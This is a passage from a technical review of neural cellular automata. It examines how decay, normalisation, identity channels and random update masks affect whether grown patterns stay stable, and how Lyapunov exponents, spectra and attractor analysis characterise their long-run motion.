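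Decay of the state works differently. The cell loses a fixed fraction $\delta$ of its old value at each step:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\delta)\,x_t + f(x_t)$$

If no update is larger than $M$ and the decay rate is $\delta$, the state can't settle above $M/\delta$. With updates of at most 0.1 and a decay of 2 per cent, the limit is 5. Decay also lowers the factor by which deviations grow. A decay of 3 per cent turns a factor of 1.02 into 0.99, so deviations shrink instead of growing.

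However, the rule has to be trained with the decay in place. A colour that should stay at 1 now loses 0.03 per step, and the network must replace exactly that amount. Adding the decay to an already trained rule that produces no update at the target would make the colour fade. The reset gate of Sandler and colleagues is an adaptable form of decay, and their experiment is among the few to test such a device by leaving it out.

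### Normalisation and the attention-based NCA

Layer normalisation, a standard part of current language models, rescales a list of numbers to a fixed mean and spread. For a list $v$ with mean $\bar{v}$ and variance $s^2$, it computes

$$\operatorname{LN}(v)_k = g_k\,\frac{v_k-\bar{v}}{\sqrt{s^2+\eta}}+b_k$$

where $g_k$ and $b_k$ are learned and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling every number in $v$ leaves the result practically unchanged.

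Tesfaldet, Nowrouzezahrai and Pal (2022), in *Attention-based Neural Cellular Automata*, used layer normalisation in an NCA that removes noise from pictures. Its cells use attention to calculate how much weight to give each neighbour's information. Training rollouts lasted between 8 and 32 steps, and every second batch came from a pool. In an example that ran for 2,784 updates, 87 times the longest training rollout, the cell states remained stable, while those of an NCA based on convolutions, the fixed local filters common in image networks, diverged.

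The attention-based model also withstood damage better. Tesfaldet and colleagues twice replaced a randomly placed quarter of the grid with random values, which they had not done in training. The attention-based model remained stable, while the other model diverged again.

They describe their model as fairly contractive (it tends to bring different states closer together) and attribute this to layer normalisation, but the normalisation only guarantees a limit on the size of each update. The model normalises the numbers inside the network, including the input to the last layer, and then adds the network's output to the old state, so the state itself has no limit. If every update added 0.01 to a channel, the channel would rise by almost 28 over 2,784 updates. Normalisation of this kind rules out exponential growth, in which larger states produce ever larger updates, but permits steady drift.

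Layer normalisation can even enlarge small differences between inputs. Without the learned factors, it turns (0.01, −0.01) into approximately (1, −1) and (−0.01, 0.01) into approximately (−1, 1), so the two end up about a hundred times as far apart.

The experiments also suggest that normalisation is not the whole explanation. When Tesfaldet and colleagues stacked two or three blocks of attention in the rule, each with its own normalisation, the cell states diverged. The quality of the restored pictures fell from 26.5 decibels with one block to 10.8 with two and 9.7 with three. The researchers could not explain this, since they expected both the normalisation and their overflow loss to keep the rule contractive. They trained the deeper versions with a memory-saving method that slightly changes rounding, but several single-block versions trained the same way worked well.

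The study does not include a test with the normalisation removed, which would be more informative. The two models differ in too many other ways, such as how cells combine information and the number of parameters (about 92,500 against 54,000). Each result also comes from a single random seed. Attention, normalisation, the pool and the overflow loss may all have contributed to the 2,784 stable updates, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

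### An identity channel

All these devices limit how large a value may become. Stovold instead gave one extra channel an exact target, aiming to prevent the tumour-like growths that appear when patterns are close together.

Stovold trained three models to grow a gecko, each with 17 channels instead of 16. Model A, the control, had no constraint on its extra channel. Model B had to produce the value 1 in the extra channel of every living cell. Model C had to copy the value in its seed (0, 0.5 or 1 during training) to that channel in every living cell. Stovold calls this seed value the organism's identity, and hoped that different values would help neighbouring patterns tell their own cells from foreign ones.

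Every gecko grew alone during training. For the test, Stovold placed two seeds on the same grid and ran it for 1,000 steps. He varied the horizontal distance between the seeds from 6 to 18 cells, shifted each vertically, and planted the second up to 250 steps after the first. This gave 560 arrangements per model. He compared each result with an ideal picture of two intact geckos.

The control varied much more than the other two models at every distance except 18, where the geckos were too far apart to interact. To compare two models, Stovold estimated how often a randomly chosen run of one has a larger error than a randomly chosen run of the other. Equal models would score 0.5. Against model B, the control scored 0.69 at a distance of 9 cells and 0.67 at 12. At 6 cells, where the geckos had the least room, the control and model B did not differ significantly. For these models, the improvement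 is therefore moderate and depends on the distance.

The error also understates the stability of model C. The ideal picture shows both geckos in their original places, so a gecko that moves counts as an error even if it is intact. Some of model C's geckos moved away from each other and kept their shape, although training had included neither movement nor neighbours. In two examples, one gecko moved after about 175 and 350 steps of contact. Stovold argues that a pattern that moves intact is just as stable as one that stays still.

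A single identity value was enough to improve stability. A likely reason is that the constraint gives training a second, partly redundant measure of where the figure ends, so a stray cell outside the boundary causes an error in two channels instead of one. Stability is unlikely to depend on distinguishing one pattern from another, because both geckos in a model B test carry the same value. The number 1 in every living cell also adds little information, because alpha already has a target of 1 throughout the figure.

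Model C geckos with a seed value of 0 broke up more often than those with 0.5 or 1, which fits this explanation. Stovold suspects that the model had to learn too many similar attractors, or that training a network to output zeros causes difficulties. A third possibility is that 0 does not mark a cell as part of the figure, because it is also the value of empty space.

The study's main weakness is that it trained only one model of each type. The 1,680 pairs of geckos show how these three models behave in many arrangements, but not how reliably the constraint produces a stable rule. Zuo and colleagues found that models trained in the same way can behave very differently in the long run, so part of the gap between the control and the others could be due to chance. Training several models of each type would show whether it is.

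### A bounded state can still be the wrong picture

Limiting the size of cell values rules out only extreme values. Colour channels kept between 0 and 1 can still display any picture, including a gecko with a missing leg. An empty grid also meets any such limit, because all its values are zero.

Keeping cell values bounded does little to guarantee that a pattern stays on target. In the runs of Zuo and colleagues, none of the 30 models diverged, but most of the seed-trained ones went off-target. The clearest cases are the two damage-trained hearts that failed without the living mask. At step 4,096, no number in either grid was larger than 1.21 in absolute value. Some models in the same group that kept their pattern with the mask on had values of up to 1.35, so the size of the values alone would not have shown which grids had failed.

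Switching off the mask also showed that a pattern can spread over much of the grid while the state values of its cells stay moderate. In six of the 30 models, the number of living cells was more than 20 per cent higher than in the same run with the mask on, and in the most extreme case it was about 8.9 times as high. The largest state value in any model was about 16.5, far below the divergence threshold of 1,000.

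Bounded targets don't replace a sample pool either. Spitznagel and Keuper trained NCAs to sort small colour photographs into ten classes, using squared error against targets of 0 and 1. Without a pool, accuracy was 43.8 per cent during steps 32 to 64 but 8.1 per cent at step 300, slightly below the 10 per cent expected from guessing. With a pool, the same architecture started at 41.1 per cent and reached 46.1 per cent. Only the version with the pool had been trained to reach the targets from old states.

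The smiley face lost its eyes even with clipping, which enforces a limit on cell values at every step. A cell changes from "eye" to "face" when one value rises above another, and this can happen within any limit on their size.

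## Random updates and their effect on stability

Researchers often credit the random update mask, another part of the 2020 design, with making patterns more stable. The mask makes each cell skip about half of its updates. This randomness could help training find a good rule, or the trained rule could need it to keep working. Most studies use the same mask during and after training, so they can't separate these two effects.

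### Why cells skip updates

Mordvintsev told Quanta Magazine that patterns looked "very unnatural" when all cells updated at once, which was one motive for updating them at random. *Self-Organising Textures*, by Niklasson, Mordvintsev and colleagues, gives two more practical reasons. The first is that random updates remove the need for a shared clock. The second is that if all cells of a texture start in the same state and update at once, they compute the same change and the grid stays uniform. When only a random subset updates, neighbours begin to differ after one step. A picture that grows from a seed doesn't need this help, because the seed already makes the cells around it differ.

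Skipped updates also mean that cells must respond sensibly to neighbours whose states are out of date. With an update probability of 0.5, one cell in eight has missed the last three updates. *Asynchronicity in Neural Cellular Automata* (Niklasson, Mordvintsev and Randazzo, 2021) focuses on this subject. Zuo and colleagues cite it for two advantages of random updates, local operation and robustness to changes in timing.

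The model can fail to learn if cells skip too many updates. Masumori and colleagues found training unstable at an update probability of 0.1. At that rate, a cell updates about 6 to 10 times in a rollout of 64 to 96 steps, which may be too few to grow the full lizard pattern.

### Swapping the schedule after training

To separate the effect of the update schedule during training from its effect when the trained models run, Zuo and colleagues trained ten models in which every cell updated at every step and ten in which each cell updated with probability 0.5. All 20 used a sample pool and a learning rate of 0.002. Half of each group grew a flower and half a heart. Zuo and colleagues then froze the weights and ran the models under both schedules.

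| Updates during training | Error below 0.02 at step 96 | Retained after 4,096 steps with every cell updating |
|---|---|---|
| Every cell | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Random half | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The fourth retained model in the top row produces a deformed heart. Its error of about 0.029 is too high to pass the test at step 96 but is well within the looser long-run limit of 0.15. If the training schedule made no difference to success at step 96, a split this uneven would occur about 3 times in 1,000.

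The other six failures were empty grids, although synchronous training, in which every cell updates, had often come close to success. Training error was recorded for nine of the ten synchronous runs, and in all nine it fell below 0.001 at some point. Zuo and colleagues repeated one failed flower run and saved the rule at iteration 1,053 of 8,000. This early rule had an error of 0.002 at step 96 and 0.016 at step 4,096. With the rule from the end of training, the grid was dead by step 47.

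Training may also get stuck on empty grids. An empty grid contributes no gradient, so training can't recover if every rollout in a batch dies. Random updates make rollouts from the same seed differ, so a few may survive and still provide a gradient. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is correct, smaller weight changes should also help, because they make training less likely to overshoot into a rule that kills everything.

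Zuo and colleagues retrained two of the failed flower models synchronously at lower learning rates, 0.001 and 0.0005, and all four new runs passed at step 96. Random updates thus made training more reliable at one learning rate, but training can work without them. Kvalsund and Stovold's gecko also learned with every cell updating. The four extra runs were a small exploratory check that included no heart models and had no reported results at step 4,096.

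It is also unclear whether the randomness itself helped, because an update probability of 0.5 also halves the average change per step. Zuo and colleagues did not train a synchronous model with all its updates multiplied by 0.5, which would have the same average change without any randomness.

The result for finished rules is clearer. All ten models trained with random updates held their pattern for 4,096 steps without them, though ten successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26 per cent. At step 1,024, 12 of the 13 models that had passed the first test were slightly less accurate under the schedule they had not trained with. The median change was 0.0011 for models trained with random updates and 0.0023 for the three trained without.

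Nor are random updates enough to make a pattern last, since the seed-trained models that lost theirs had used the same mask throughout.

### Results from other automata

Sakour (2025), in *Conditional Morphogenesis*, reports an apparent exception. Sakour trained one NCA to grow any of ten digits. Each run started from the seed and lasted 64 steps, with an update probability of 0.5. When every cell updated at every step, the digits had blurred edges and ghost-like traces. Sakour concludes that randomness prevents errors caused by synchronised cells.

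Sakour illustrates the blurring without the random update mask in one figure and gives no measurements. Each cell made 64 updates in those 64 steps, twice the average in training, so the blurring could be ordinary drift past the training horizon. The digits also changed with the mask on. Between steps 64 and 128, as the average number of updates per cell rose from 32 to 64, the mean squared difference reached 0.0297. Sakour calls this stable, but it is larger than the error Zuo and colleagues allow for a successful picture. Comparing synchronous digits at step 32 with randomly updated ones at step 64 would help show whether the blurring comes from synchronous updating or from the extra updates.

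Miotti, Niklasson and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Logic Cellular Automata*, made the opposite switch, from synchronous training to random updates. Their cells hold only zeros and ones, and the shared rule is a circuit of logic gates. A rule that had learned to draw a checkerboard synchronously still drew it when a random 60 per cent of cells updated at each step. Another rule, trained with random updates, had consistently lower errors than the first when a 10 × 10 block of cells stopped working. But Miotti and colleagues tested both rules with random updates, which favoured the rule trained with them.

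Randomness can help while a rule runs if the task involves a search. Etcheverry and colleagues found that random updates were critical for NCAs to solve Sudoku puzzles harder than those in training. They suggest that uneven updates help the grid leave states in which only a few digits conflict. Adding noise to the cell states during tests improved accuracy further. However, the same disturbance could harm a pattern such as the lizard, which has to stay in its finished state.

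### The average deviation and its size

A linear rule shows exactly what skipped updates do to small deviations. Zuo and colleagues consider a grid that wraps around at the edges, with one number per cell:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + M_t A x_t$$

Here $x_t$ lists the cells' deviations from the target, $A$ is the same local rule at every cell, and $M_t$ applies each cell's update with probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. Averaging over all possible masks gives

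$$\mathbb{E}[x_{t+1}] = (I + \alpha A)\,\mathbb{E}[x_t]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average and $I$ leaves a state unchanged. If a full update multiplies some spatial pattern of deviations by $\mu$, random updates multiply its average by $1 + \alpha(\mu - 1)$.

With $\alpha = 0.5$, a factor of −1.4 becomes −0.2, so a deviation that overshot and grew now shrinks on average. Multiplying updates by a fixed $\epsilon$ gives the same formula and has the same limitation. Skipping updates can correct overshooting, but it only delays slow growth.

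The average can also be misleading when updates overshoot. For example, if a cell's full update flips its sign, so that $A = -2$, and the update is applied with probability one half, a cell starting at 1 is equally likely to be at 1 or −1 after one step. From then on its average is zero because the two outcomes cancel, but the cell itself is always at distance 1 from the target.

For one cell, the average squared deviation changes by a factor of

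$$(1-\alpha) + \alpha\mu^2$$

at each step. This is above 1 whenever $\mu^2$ is, so skipping updates at random can never stabilise a single unstable cell. On a grid it sometimes can, because overshooting often arises when neighbours all move at once. If some of them wait, the others respond to values that have not yet changed.

### The exact condition on a grid

Any state of the grid is a sum of waves, from broad ripples to a checkerboard, and the rule $A$ multiplies each wave $\omega$ by a number $\hat a(\omega)$. Let $P_t(\omega)$ be the average squared size of that wave at step $t$, and let $n$ be the number of cells. Zuo and colleagues prove that

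$$P_{t+1}(\omega) = |1+\alpha\hat a(\omega)|^2 P_t(\omega) + \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\sum_{\omega'}|\hat a(\omega')|^2 P_t(\omega')$$

The first term is the effect of the average rule. The second comes from the mask, which updates some cells of a smooth wave and leaves the others unchanged. The resulting speckle contains waves of every length, so each wave adds to the size of all the others.

Waves with $\hat a(\omega)=0$ are neutral: the rule does nothing to them. All other waves die out in the mean-square sense (their average squared size goes to zero) exactly when $|1+\alpha\hat a(\omega)|<1$ for each of them and the following sum over the same waves is below 1:

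$$S = \frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}\sum_{\omega}\frac{|\hat a(\omega)|^2}{1-|1+\alpha\hat a(\omega)|^2}$$

$S$ works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. It is the total amount of new speckle that one unit of speckle produces before it fades. Below 1, the disturbance dies out. For the cell that flips its sign, $n=1$, $\hat a=-2$ and $\alpha=1/2$, so the average rule gives $|1-1|^2=0$ and

$$S = \frac{1/4}{1}\cdot\frac{4}{1-0} = 1$$

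The cell is exactly on the boundary, which agrees with a deviation that neither grows nor shrinks.

Any speckle that enters a neutral wave remains there. Once the other waves have died out, a neutral wave stays at whatever size it has reached. Random updates can therefore shift a grid permanently in directions that the rule doesn't correct.

#### A test with diffusion

Zuo and colleagues checked the condition on a 32 × 32 grid in which each cell moves towards its four neighbours:

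$$x \leftarrow x + m\,c\,(\text{sum of the four neighbours} - 4x)$$

The mask value $m$ is 0 or 1, and $c$ sets the strength of the pull. When every cell updates, each step multiplies a checkerboard pattern by $1-8c$, so the pattern grows when $c$ exceeds 0.25. The test covered nine values of $c$ from 0.20 to 0.70, each at three update probabilities, with three simulations per setting.

| Update probability | Largest tested $c$ at which the average decays | Largest tested $c$ at which $S$ and the simulations also show decay |
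|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Random updates stabilise this system over part of the range. At $c=0.40$, a full update multiplies the checkerboard by −2.2, but deviations die out when half of the cells update. A test based on the average alone wrongly predicts decay in four settings: $c=0.45$ at an update probability of 0.5, and $c=0.50$, 0.60 and 0.70 at 0.25. The exact condition was right in all four and agreed with the simulations in 26 of 27 settings overall. The exception was a checkerboard with a factor of exactly −1, which a finite simulation can't classify reliably.

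Multiplying every update by $\alpha$, instead of applying it with probability $\alpha$, would remove the speckle and keep the same average. Stability would then depend only on the average, and the four misjudged settings would be stable. So in this model, the smaller average step stabilises the grid, while the randomness makes it less stable.

#### How far this applies to trained NCAs

The proof covers a fixed linear rule without a living mask, and Zuo and colleagues do not claim that it explains why synchronous training failed. They also approximated their 30 trained NCAs by linear rules around the state at step 96. In this approximation, they found 803 patterns of deviation that grow when every cell updates, 499 of which would shrink on average at an update probability of 0.5. Yet the ten models trained with a pool alone kept their pictures when every cell updated, so growth in the linear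 approximation evidently need not destroy a picture.

Unlike noise added directly to cell states, the random mask only determines which updates take effect. If the updates are all zero once the pattern is finished, skipping some of them changes nothing, so the mask disturbs the grid only when the cells have already deviated from that pattern.

### Varying the update probability in training

In *Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI*, Xu and Miikkulainen (2025) trained a separate NCA with about 10,000 parameters for each ARC puzzle, where a solver has to infer how to transform a coloured grid from a few examples. They drew a new masking probability for each training rollout, typically from between 0 and 0.75. A masked cell moved a random part of the way to its new state instead of skipping the update entirely.

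Xu and Miikkulainen report that models trained with a fixed update probability often did not converge consistently, while models trained with varied probabilities gave stable results even when every cell updated. They also report that the models trained with varied probabilities were more stable in the long run, and they compare this to the effect of a sample pool.

The evidence for that last benefit is weak. It comes from preliminary experiments for which Xu and Miikkulainen give no measurements, and the main experiments lasted only 10 steps. The training error also covered every step, which rewards a rule for reaching the answer early and then keeping it, so the varied mask may not be the only cause of the benefit. One rule, trained to draw spirals on small grids, drew a coherent spiral on a 100 × 100 grid over 110 steps with random updates. This shows that a rule can keep working far beyond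 its training length, but Xu and Miikkulainen don't compare it with the same rule trained at a fixed probability.

If a masked cell makes half of its update on average, ten steps amount to about 6 to 10 full updates, depending on the probability drawn. Varying the mask is then similar to varying the length of the rollout, and probably does as little to prevent slow drift.

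## What kind of steady state a lasting pattern is

A picture can look still for thousands of steps while the grid's cell values keep changing. The grid may be at rest, or it may be moving around a loop too small to see. A small disturbance fades completely in a grid at rest, but it can permanently shift the timing of a grid on a loop. In 2026, several groups used standard tools from dynamical systems theory to find out what trained NCAs do.

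### Four kinds of long-run motion

If every cell updates at every step, the whole rule is a function $F$ with $x_{t+1} = F(x_t)$. A grid whose values stay bounded can then settle into four main kinds of motion:

- At a fixed point, $F(x) = x$ and nothing changes.
- On a cycle, the same states return after a fixed number of steps.
- Quasi-periodic motion combines rhythms that never line up exactly, so the grid comes very close to earlier states without repeating one.
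- Chaotic motion never repeats either, and it amplifies tiny differences.

The Lyapunov exponent helps to tell these apart. To estimate it, Kvalsund and Stovold copy a grid, add a random disturbance of size $\delta_0 = 0.0001$ and apply the rule once to both versions. They record how much the distance between the two has changed, rescale the disturbance to its original size without altering its new direction, and repeat. The exponent is the average over $N$ steps:

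$$\lambda_1 \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\ln\frac{\delta_t}{\delta_0}$$

A rule that multiplies every deviation by 1.02 has an exponent of $\ln 1.02 \approx 0.0198$, and one that multiplies them by 0.98 has an exponent of −0.0202. In a grid with many numbers, the disturbance soon turns towards the direction that grows fastest, so this procedure finds the largest exponent. To find the next largest as well, the procedure can follow several disturbances at once and keep them at right angles to each other.

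An exponent of zero means a displacement neither grows nor shrinks. Two states on the same loop behave like two runners who circle a track at the same speed and stay the same distance apart.

A Fourier spectrum adds information about rhythm. It splits the changes in the grid into sine waves and measures the strength of each frequency.

| Motion | Lyapunov exponents | Fourier spectrum |
|---|---|---|
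| Fixed point | All negative | No peaks |
| Cycle | One zero, the rest negative | One basic frequency and its multiples |
| Quasi-periodic, with $k$ rhythms | $k$ zeros, the rest negative | $k$ basic frequencies, with their multiples and sums |
| Chaos | At least one positive | A broad band of frequencies |

The two methods complement each other because estimated exponents are imprecise. Kvalsund and Stovold tested their procedure on the Lorenz system, a textbook example of chaos with known exponents of 0.906, 0 and −14.573, and obtained 1.005, 0.003 and −14.953. An exponent whose true value is zero can therefore be estimated as slightly positive or negative.

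### Three geckos that keep moving

Kvalsund and Stovold trained three gecko models with a sample pool, damage and no random updates. The models differed only in their random starting weights. Each grid first ran for 2,000 to 4,000 steps to settle, but none of the three had come to rest by the end of that run.

| Model | Largest exponents | Basic frequencies | Probable motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0, −0.002, −0.007 | 1 | Periodic |
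| 2 | −0.005, −0.005, −0.007, −0.007 | 4 | Quasi-periodic |
| 3 | −0.009, −0.014 | 3 | Quasi-periodic |

No exponent was positive, so there is no sign of chaos. The movement is also tiny. Model 1's state moves around a loop about 0.016 across, measured over all the numbers in the grid together. Even if all the movement were in one colour value of one cell, that value would change by only about four of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary screen.

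The negative exponents of models 2 and 3 mean that every small difference shrinks, so the oscillation itself might be dying out, and the grid might later reach a fixed point. To check, Kvalsund and Stovold ran both models for 60,000 steps. Every 2,000 steps, they added up the distances of the grid's states from the centre of their motion. The sum averaged 726 for model 2, with a standard deviation of 0.4, and 344 for model 3, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Neither sum trended downward.

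They conclude that the missing zeros are probably numerical error. The long runs rule out decay at the measured rate, since an oscillation that lost 0.5 per cent per step would shrink by a factor of about $10^{130}$ in 60,000 steps.

The negative exponents of models 2 and 3 could also mean that these models are on very long, exactly repeating cycles. The zeros in the table of signatures belong to systems that change continuously, but an NCA changes in whole steps. If its states repeat exactly after a whole number of steps, and nearby states approach that cycle, all the exponents are negative, because no state can be slightly ahead of another in time. By the same reasoning, model 1's zero exponent suggests that its grid goes around a closed loop without landing on exactly the same points each time. Its main frequency is 0.183, which would mean one round about every 5.5 steps if the unit is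 cycles per step.

Model 3 began oscillating early in training. It had no recognisable attractor at iteration 1,000, but by iteration 2,000 it was oscillating, with an exponent of 0.00006. By the end of training the exponent had fallen to −0.009, so further training seems to have strengthened the damping without stopping the oscillation.

Researchers often assumed that a well-functioning NCA converges to a fixed point, and they associated oscillation with failure, for example in cells that could not settle on one label for an ambiguous digit. The geckos, however, oscillate while the picture stays stable. The study covers only one picture and three models, so it is unclear how common this is. It also leaves out the random update mask, under which a grid can't follow a fixed path, so "attractor" needs a different definition.

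### A repaired picture with a different hidden state

Kvalsund and Stovold added small random noise with a standard deviation of 0.002 to the finished geckos, and models 1 and 3 returned to their original motion in all five trials shown for each. They then erased circular parts of the pattern, as in training. Every gecko grew back, but some of the grids settled into a second mode of motion.

In model 1, the second mode is another loop 0.6 away from the original, more than 35 times the width of either axis of the original loop. Runs that returned to the original ended within about 0.0009 of it. In model 3, the second mode is 1.7 away and has a different shape. The runs that reached it ended within 0.004 of each other, so they had evidently arrived at the same alternative.

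These distances are too small to make a practical difference to an ordinary test of the picture, such as a repair score. Even if the whole difference were in the four visible channels, the mean squared difference between the two modes' average pictures would be about 0.00002 for model 1 and 0.00014 for model 3, far below the limit of 0.02 that Zuo and colleagues use.

So "full recovery" can mean that the picture has returned, or that the whole grid has, including its hidden numbers. The difference matters in practice if the hidden numbers affect how the pattern responds to the next injury. Repeated damage might even move a grid through a series of hidden states while each repair looks perfect. Nobody has tested this in the geckos.

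It is also uncertain whether the second modes are permanent. Kvalsund and Stovold followed the damaged grids for 1,500 steps, compared with 60,000 for the originals. They consider a separate attractor more likely than a slow return to the original one, because the grid had approached the original attractor quickly when it grew from the seed. Running the second mode for 60,000 steps as well would test this better.

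#### Returning to the wrong picture

Damage can also lead to an attractor that looks different. In *Visualising the Attractor Landscape of Neural Cellular Automata*, Stovold, Kvalsund and colleagues (2026) studied a gecko that switches between green and blue each time it receives an external signal. They recorded 20,000 steps, with a signal every 150 steps, and compressed each grid of 61,200 numbers to two using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a shorter description.

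Plotted this way, the grid's path after 2,000 training iterations led from the seed to a green gecko and then to a blue one. After 4,000, it formed a closed loop between the two colours. However, a flat plot can be misleading because a spiral looks like a circle from above, so each "green" state might be a new one.

Stovold and colleagues therefore used persistent homology, which works on the original high-dimensional data. The method connects every pair of points within a given distance, gradually increases that distance, and records which holes in the resulting shape persist. A single large hole persisted, as expected if the gecko returns to the same green state each time.

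They then set the middle of the grid to zero at step 600, while the gecko was blue. The gecko healed but turned green and stayed green until the end of the run. In another run, the signals continued after the damage. The next signal arrived before the grid had fully settled, and the grid spiralled between the two attractors.

Stovold and colleagues explain the change of colour with a map of which way the rule moves the grid from different states. States in the upper part of the map lead to green and those in the lower part lead to blue, and the damage had pushed the grid into the upper part. The boundary between the two parts is approximate, because the map has only two dimensions and they had to reconstruct full grids from points on it. The wrong colour, however, is clearly visible in the pictures.

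This example also shows a weakness of persistent homology as a test of repair. A loop with a path attached has the same topology as a loop alone, so the analysis still finds one hole even though the gecko ended up the wrong colour.

A similar effect may explain some failed repairs of ordinary pictures. *Mixtures of Neural Cellular Automata* (2025) reports that a single-rule NCA often produced the same few wrong images after noise corrupted a quarter of its pixels. A whale repeatedly came back cut in half or with extra eyes, and an avocado came back smaller and without its seed. These recurring images suggest unwanted attractors, because the results should vary more if the rule were merely failing to repair random damage. However, the paper shows the images only 100 steps after the damage, when the grids could still have been changing.

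#### One attractor or many

The number of attractors also depends on what counts as a state. When Stovold and colleagues plotted single cells instead of whole grids, they found many clusters, and a cell's neighbourhood determined which cluster it joined. Training compares whole pictures with the target, which may be why the grid as a whole behaves so simply.

The cell-level data still contained the simpler structure. Stovold and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, which describes each cell using a few features from a large set, only on individual cells. Averaging these features over all living cells at each step reproduced the loop between green and blue. The method gave no comparable result for an NCA that produces a woven texture, so it may not work for every trained rule.

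### Fluctuations and repair

The hidden fluctuations that Masumori and colleagues found in a lizard pattern were similar in size at every update probability tested from 0.2 to 1, with eight models trained at each.

The fluctuations are concentrated in a few small regions, usually near the lizard's outline or its protruding parts. These regions are in similar places in all 16 channels, although the channels' average values form quite different patterns. When Masumori and colleagues disturbed each cell separately, the remaining error correlated more strongly with the size of the cell's state (0.64) than with how much the cell fluctuated (0.33), so the regions that fluctuate most aren't the lizard's weakest points.

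To check whether the whole grid returns to earlier states, they averaged the channels in each living cell and compared the resulting list of about 500 numbers across time. When every cell updated at each step, the grid often did return at regular intervals, which fits the oscillation in Kvalsund and Stovold's geckos. Some models followed more complicated paths even without random updates.

At update probabilities of 0.3 or below, the grid wandered instead of returning, probably because of the random updates. Averaging the channels hides changes that cancel out, so the motion may be more complex than these comparisons show.

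#### Blocking small updates

Masumori and colleagues also tested whether repair depends on these small movements. They erased a circle with a radius of 5 cells and allowed all updates within a larger circle around it. Outside the larger circle, they blocked only updates that averaged 0.01 or less per channel.

Repair was significantly worse when the unrestricted circle had a radius of 13 cells or less. At a radius of 14, which covered about 74 per cent of the living cells, the difference was no longer significant. This shows that repair involves much more of the body than the edge of the wound, though eight models are too few to prove that the remaining cells play no part. Some distant cells also changed most only after a delay, and the whole grid took hundreds of steps to return.

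The experiment doesn't show that fluctuation itself is useful, because blocking small updates stops slow corrections as well as the background movement. For example, a cell that would change by 0.05 in ten steps of 0.005 can't change at all. Masumori and colleagues accordingly describe their result in terms of small updates associated with fluctuations. A better test would remove the oscillation while still allowing slow changes in a consistent direction.

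### Growth after a small disturbance

The geckos' exponents describe motion after thousands of steps. Zuo and colleagues instead measured how the 30 randomly updated models in their comparison of training methods respond at step 96. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to the living cells, then ran the disturbed and undisturbed grids for 64 steps with the same random masks:

$$\lambda_{\text{pert}} = \frac{1}{64}\ln\frac{\lVert\delta_{64}\rVert}{\lVert\delta_0\rVert}$$

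The result is an average growth rate over a short period. Zuo and colleagues state that it is not a maximum Lyapunov exponent. They do not rescale the disturbance at each step or wait for the fastest-growing direction to dominate. The hidden channels may also still be settling at step 96.

The average disturbance grew in seed-trained models and shrank in those trained with a pool alone, which is consistent with how long their patterns last. Models trained with both a pool and damage had mixed results. However, the growth rate poorly predicts what will happen to an individual model's pattern.

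Disturbances shrank in 17 of the 30 models, all of which kept their patterns to step 4,096. They grew in the other 13, of which five also kept their patterns. The training method would have predicted the outcome better than the rate at which disturbances grew or shrank. All 17 models with shrinking disturbances had trained with a pool, as had three of the five that kept their patterns despite growing disturbances. Among the seed-trained models, Zuo and colleagues classed only one flower and one heart as retained, and in each of these, disturbances grew faster than in any other seed-trained model of the same picture.

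Zuo and colleagues also calculated the largest eigenvalues of their linear approximation at step 96, a matrix with the living mask frozen. Each eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix multiplies a particular pattern of deviations. If the grid were at a fixed point, an eigenvalue with an absolute value above 1 would mean that some small deviations grow.

The largest eigenvalue was above 1 in all 30 models, so it could not distinguish patterns that lasted from those that didn't. The table lists some of the most informative cases.

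| Training and target | Growth rate $\lambda_{\text{pert}}$ | Largest eigenvalue | Error at step 4,096 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed only, heart | +0.0115 | 1.020 | 0.36 | Off-target |
| Seed only, flower | +0.0080 | 1.204 | 0.35 | Off-target |
| Seed only, heart | +0.0308 | 1.250 | 0.05 | Retained |
| Pool and damage, flower | +0.0175 | 1.261 | 0.000059 | Retained |
| Pool and damage, flower | −0.0098 | 1.329 | 0.000052 | Retained |
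| Pool and damage, heart | +0.0460 | 1.188 | 0.10 | Retained |

The smallest eigenvalue in the study, 1.020, came from a heart that went off-target, and the largest, 1.329, from a flower that was almost perfect at step 4,096. If the frozen matrix applied at every step, a deviation in that flower could grow by a factor of about 80 million in 64 steps, but the measured disturbance shrank by nearly half.

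Random updates explain part of the gap, since only half of the cells change at each step. The matrix also changes as the grid moves. Suppose two matrices apply in turn:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix has an eigenvalue of 1.2, but applying one after the other multiplies every deviation by 0.6. A deviation that grows at one step shrinks by more at the next. Freezing the grid at step 96 and repeating only $A$ would therefore make the pattern look unstable when it is stable.

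A disturbance that grows over 64 steps doesn't necessarily destroy the pattern either. In the fourth model in the table, the disturbance roughly tripled, yet the picture was slightly more accurate at step 4,096 than at step 96. The growth may have been temporary, or the disturbed grid may have moved to another hidden state with the same picture. A very small disturbance can also stop growing long before it becomes visible.

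### What each measurement can establish

These measurements answer different questions, and a good result in one can accompany a bad result in another.

| Measurement | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov exponents at or below zero | Local stability: tiny disturbances do not grow along the path that the grid has reached | Larger disturbances, and whether the picture is correct |
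| Return of the whole grid after many disturbances | How much of the tested range lies in the basin of attraction | Other sizes and kinds of disturbance |
| Largest state value over a long run | Boundedness during that run | Whether the picture is correct |
| Picture error over a long run | Retention for the number of steps tested | Later steps, and the hidden state |

Frozen eigenvalues aren't in the table because they establish local stability only at a fixed point or when calculated over a complete cycle.

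A grid can be locally stable even after its picture has disappeared, because the living mask erases any small disturbance to an empty grid. Estimating the size of the basin takes many trials as well as a low exponent. If five random disturbances all lead back to the original state, up to about 45 per cent of similar disturbances could still lead elsewhere. A convincing test of a lasting pattern would therefore combine a long run with many disturbances, and compare both the picture and the hidden channels.

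### Is there a proof of stability?

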